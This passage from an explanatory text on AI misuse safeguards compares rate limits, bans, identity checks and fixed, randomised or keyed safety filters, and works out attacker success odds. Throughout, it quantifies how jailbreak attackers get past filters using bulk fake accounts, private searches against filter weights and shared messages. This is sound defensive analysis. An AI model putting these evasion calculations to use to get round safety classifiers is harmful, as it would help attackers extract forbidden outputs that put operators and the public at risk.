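### What limits on attempts add

An attack that works 2% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding within five attempts. The limit has to apply to the person, though, and most systems can only count accounts:

| Accounts, with five attempts each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
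| 1 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.996% |

A *rate limit* restricts how many requests an account can send in a given time. On its own, it only slows the attacker. At five attempts a day, an attack that works 2% of the time takes 10 days on average to succeed from one account and less than a day from 100 accounts. A ban stops the account, and identity checks make it harder to open another. Logs let the operator connect accounts that behave alike and see which attacks succeed.

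*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical AI company could combine these measures. Filters block harmful requests and log each one. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban, and a person reviews the worst cases and may report them to the authorities. Identity checks make it difficult for banned users to return. The company also pays for reports of new jailbreaks and retrains its models on them every 24 hours.

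The paper suggests testing bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, nobody gets banned. Testers are told when they would have been, and the company adds a time penalty to their score. A second group works out how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and that time sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the company bans an account after five blocked attempts and the attack works 2% of the time. The attacker loses about nine accounts on average before succeeding. If each new account takes two days to arrange, the bans add about 19 days. If each takes two weeks, they add more than four months, which might well make the attacker give up. If accounts are for sale in bulk, the bans add almost no delay.

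One of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026 used about 25,000 fake accounts, which suggests that bulk accounts are a serious problem. If each account were allowed five blocked attempts, a network of that size could make 125,000. The search that Davies and colleagues ran against Anthropic's filters took 660,000 queries from accounts exempt from bans, so the network could have finished it only if fewer than about one query in five triggered a block. Strict bans would have made the search difficult even for a very large operation, but they would have done little to stop someone who needed a few hundred attempts.

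Bans also affect innocent people. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, and the service bans anyone with five or more blocks in a month. A customer who sends 100 harmless messages a month has about a 0.34% chance of being banned, so a service with a million such customers would ban around 3,400 of them every month. In practice, the errors would probably be concentrated among fewer people, such as a nurse who keeps asking about overdoses. A suspension that staff can quickly reverse is safer than an automatic ban.

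None of these measures can limit a private search, because the operator can only count messages that reach the server. An attacker limited to five attempts can therefore use all five on the best messages from that search.

### Choosing between three filters

Suppose an operator can deploy a public filter in one of three ways: unchanged, with fresh randomness on every message, or with a secret key. The operator can also ban customers after five blocked messages. The attacker has the weights and the prompt and can search privately for as long as they like. In the staged tests, the operator found the following:

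- **Fixed filter:** the attacker's best message always gets through.
- **Fresh randomness:** the best message gets through on 2% of random draws.
- **Key:** each of the attacker's best messages works under 2% of keys. Different messages work under different keys, and 50 of them cover every key.

The attacker's chances are then:

| Filter | No cap, 1,000 attempts | Cap, one account | Cap, 100 accounts | Next message after a success |
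|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fresh randomness | Almost 100% | 9.6% | Almost 100% | 2% |
| Key | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% until the key changes |

All three filters fail without a cap on attempts, and the fixed filter fails even with one, because the attacker needs only one attempt. The cap is worth having only if the attacker's first message can fail, which requires randomness or a key. New accounts must also be hard to open. If anyone can open 100, the operator should spend the money on a better filter instead.

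For a service that checks its customers' identities, the choice between the key and fresh randomness depends on how many times an attacker needs to succeed. If a single forbidden answer causes all the harm, the two are about equally good. If the attacker has to get through many times, as a spammer does, fresh randomness is much better, because a message that gets past the key once will keep working.

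The keyed filter is even riskier when attackers share messages. Suppose 100 attackers, each with one account, copy the same five messages from a forum. About ten will get past the randomised filter. With the keyed filter, there is a 90% chance that none will and a 10% chance that all of them will. If they all do, the operator would have to notice quickly and change the key.

This operator should therefore use fresh randomness and cap the number of attempts, unless it has enough computing power to take a majority vote over many random draws. If no attack message can succeed on more than 2% of draws, a vote would stop them all, even without a cap.

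The choice depends on that 2% being accurate, so the operator should keep testing after launch. If someone finds a message that passes 40% of draws, at least one of five attempts will succeed 92% of the time. A majority vote will still block the message, but only because 40% is less than half.
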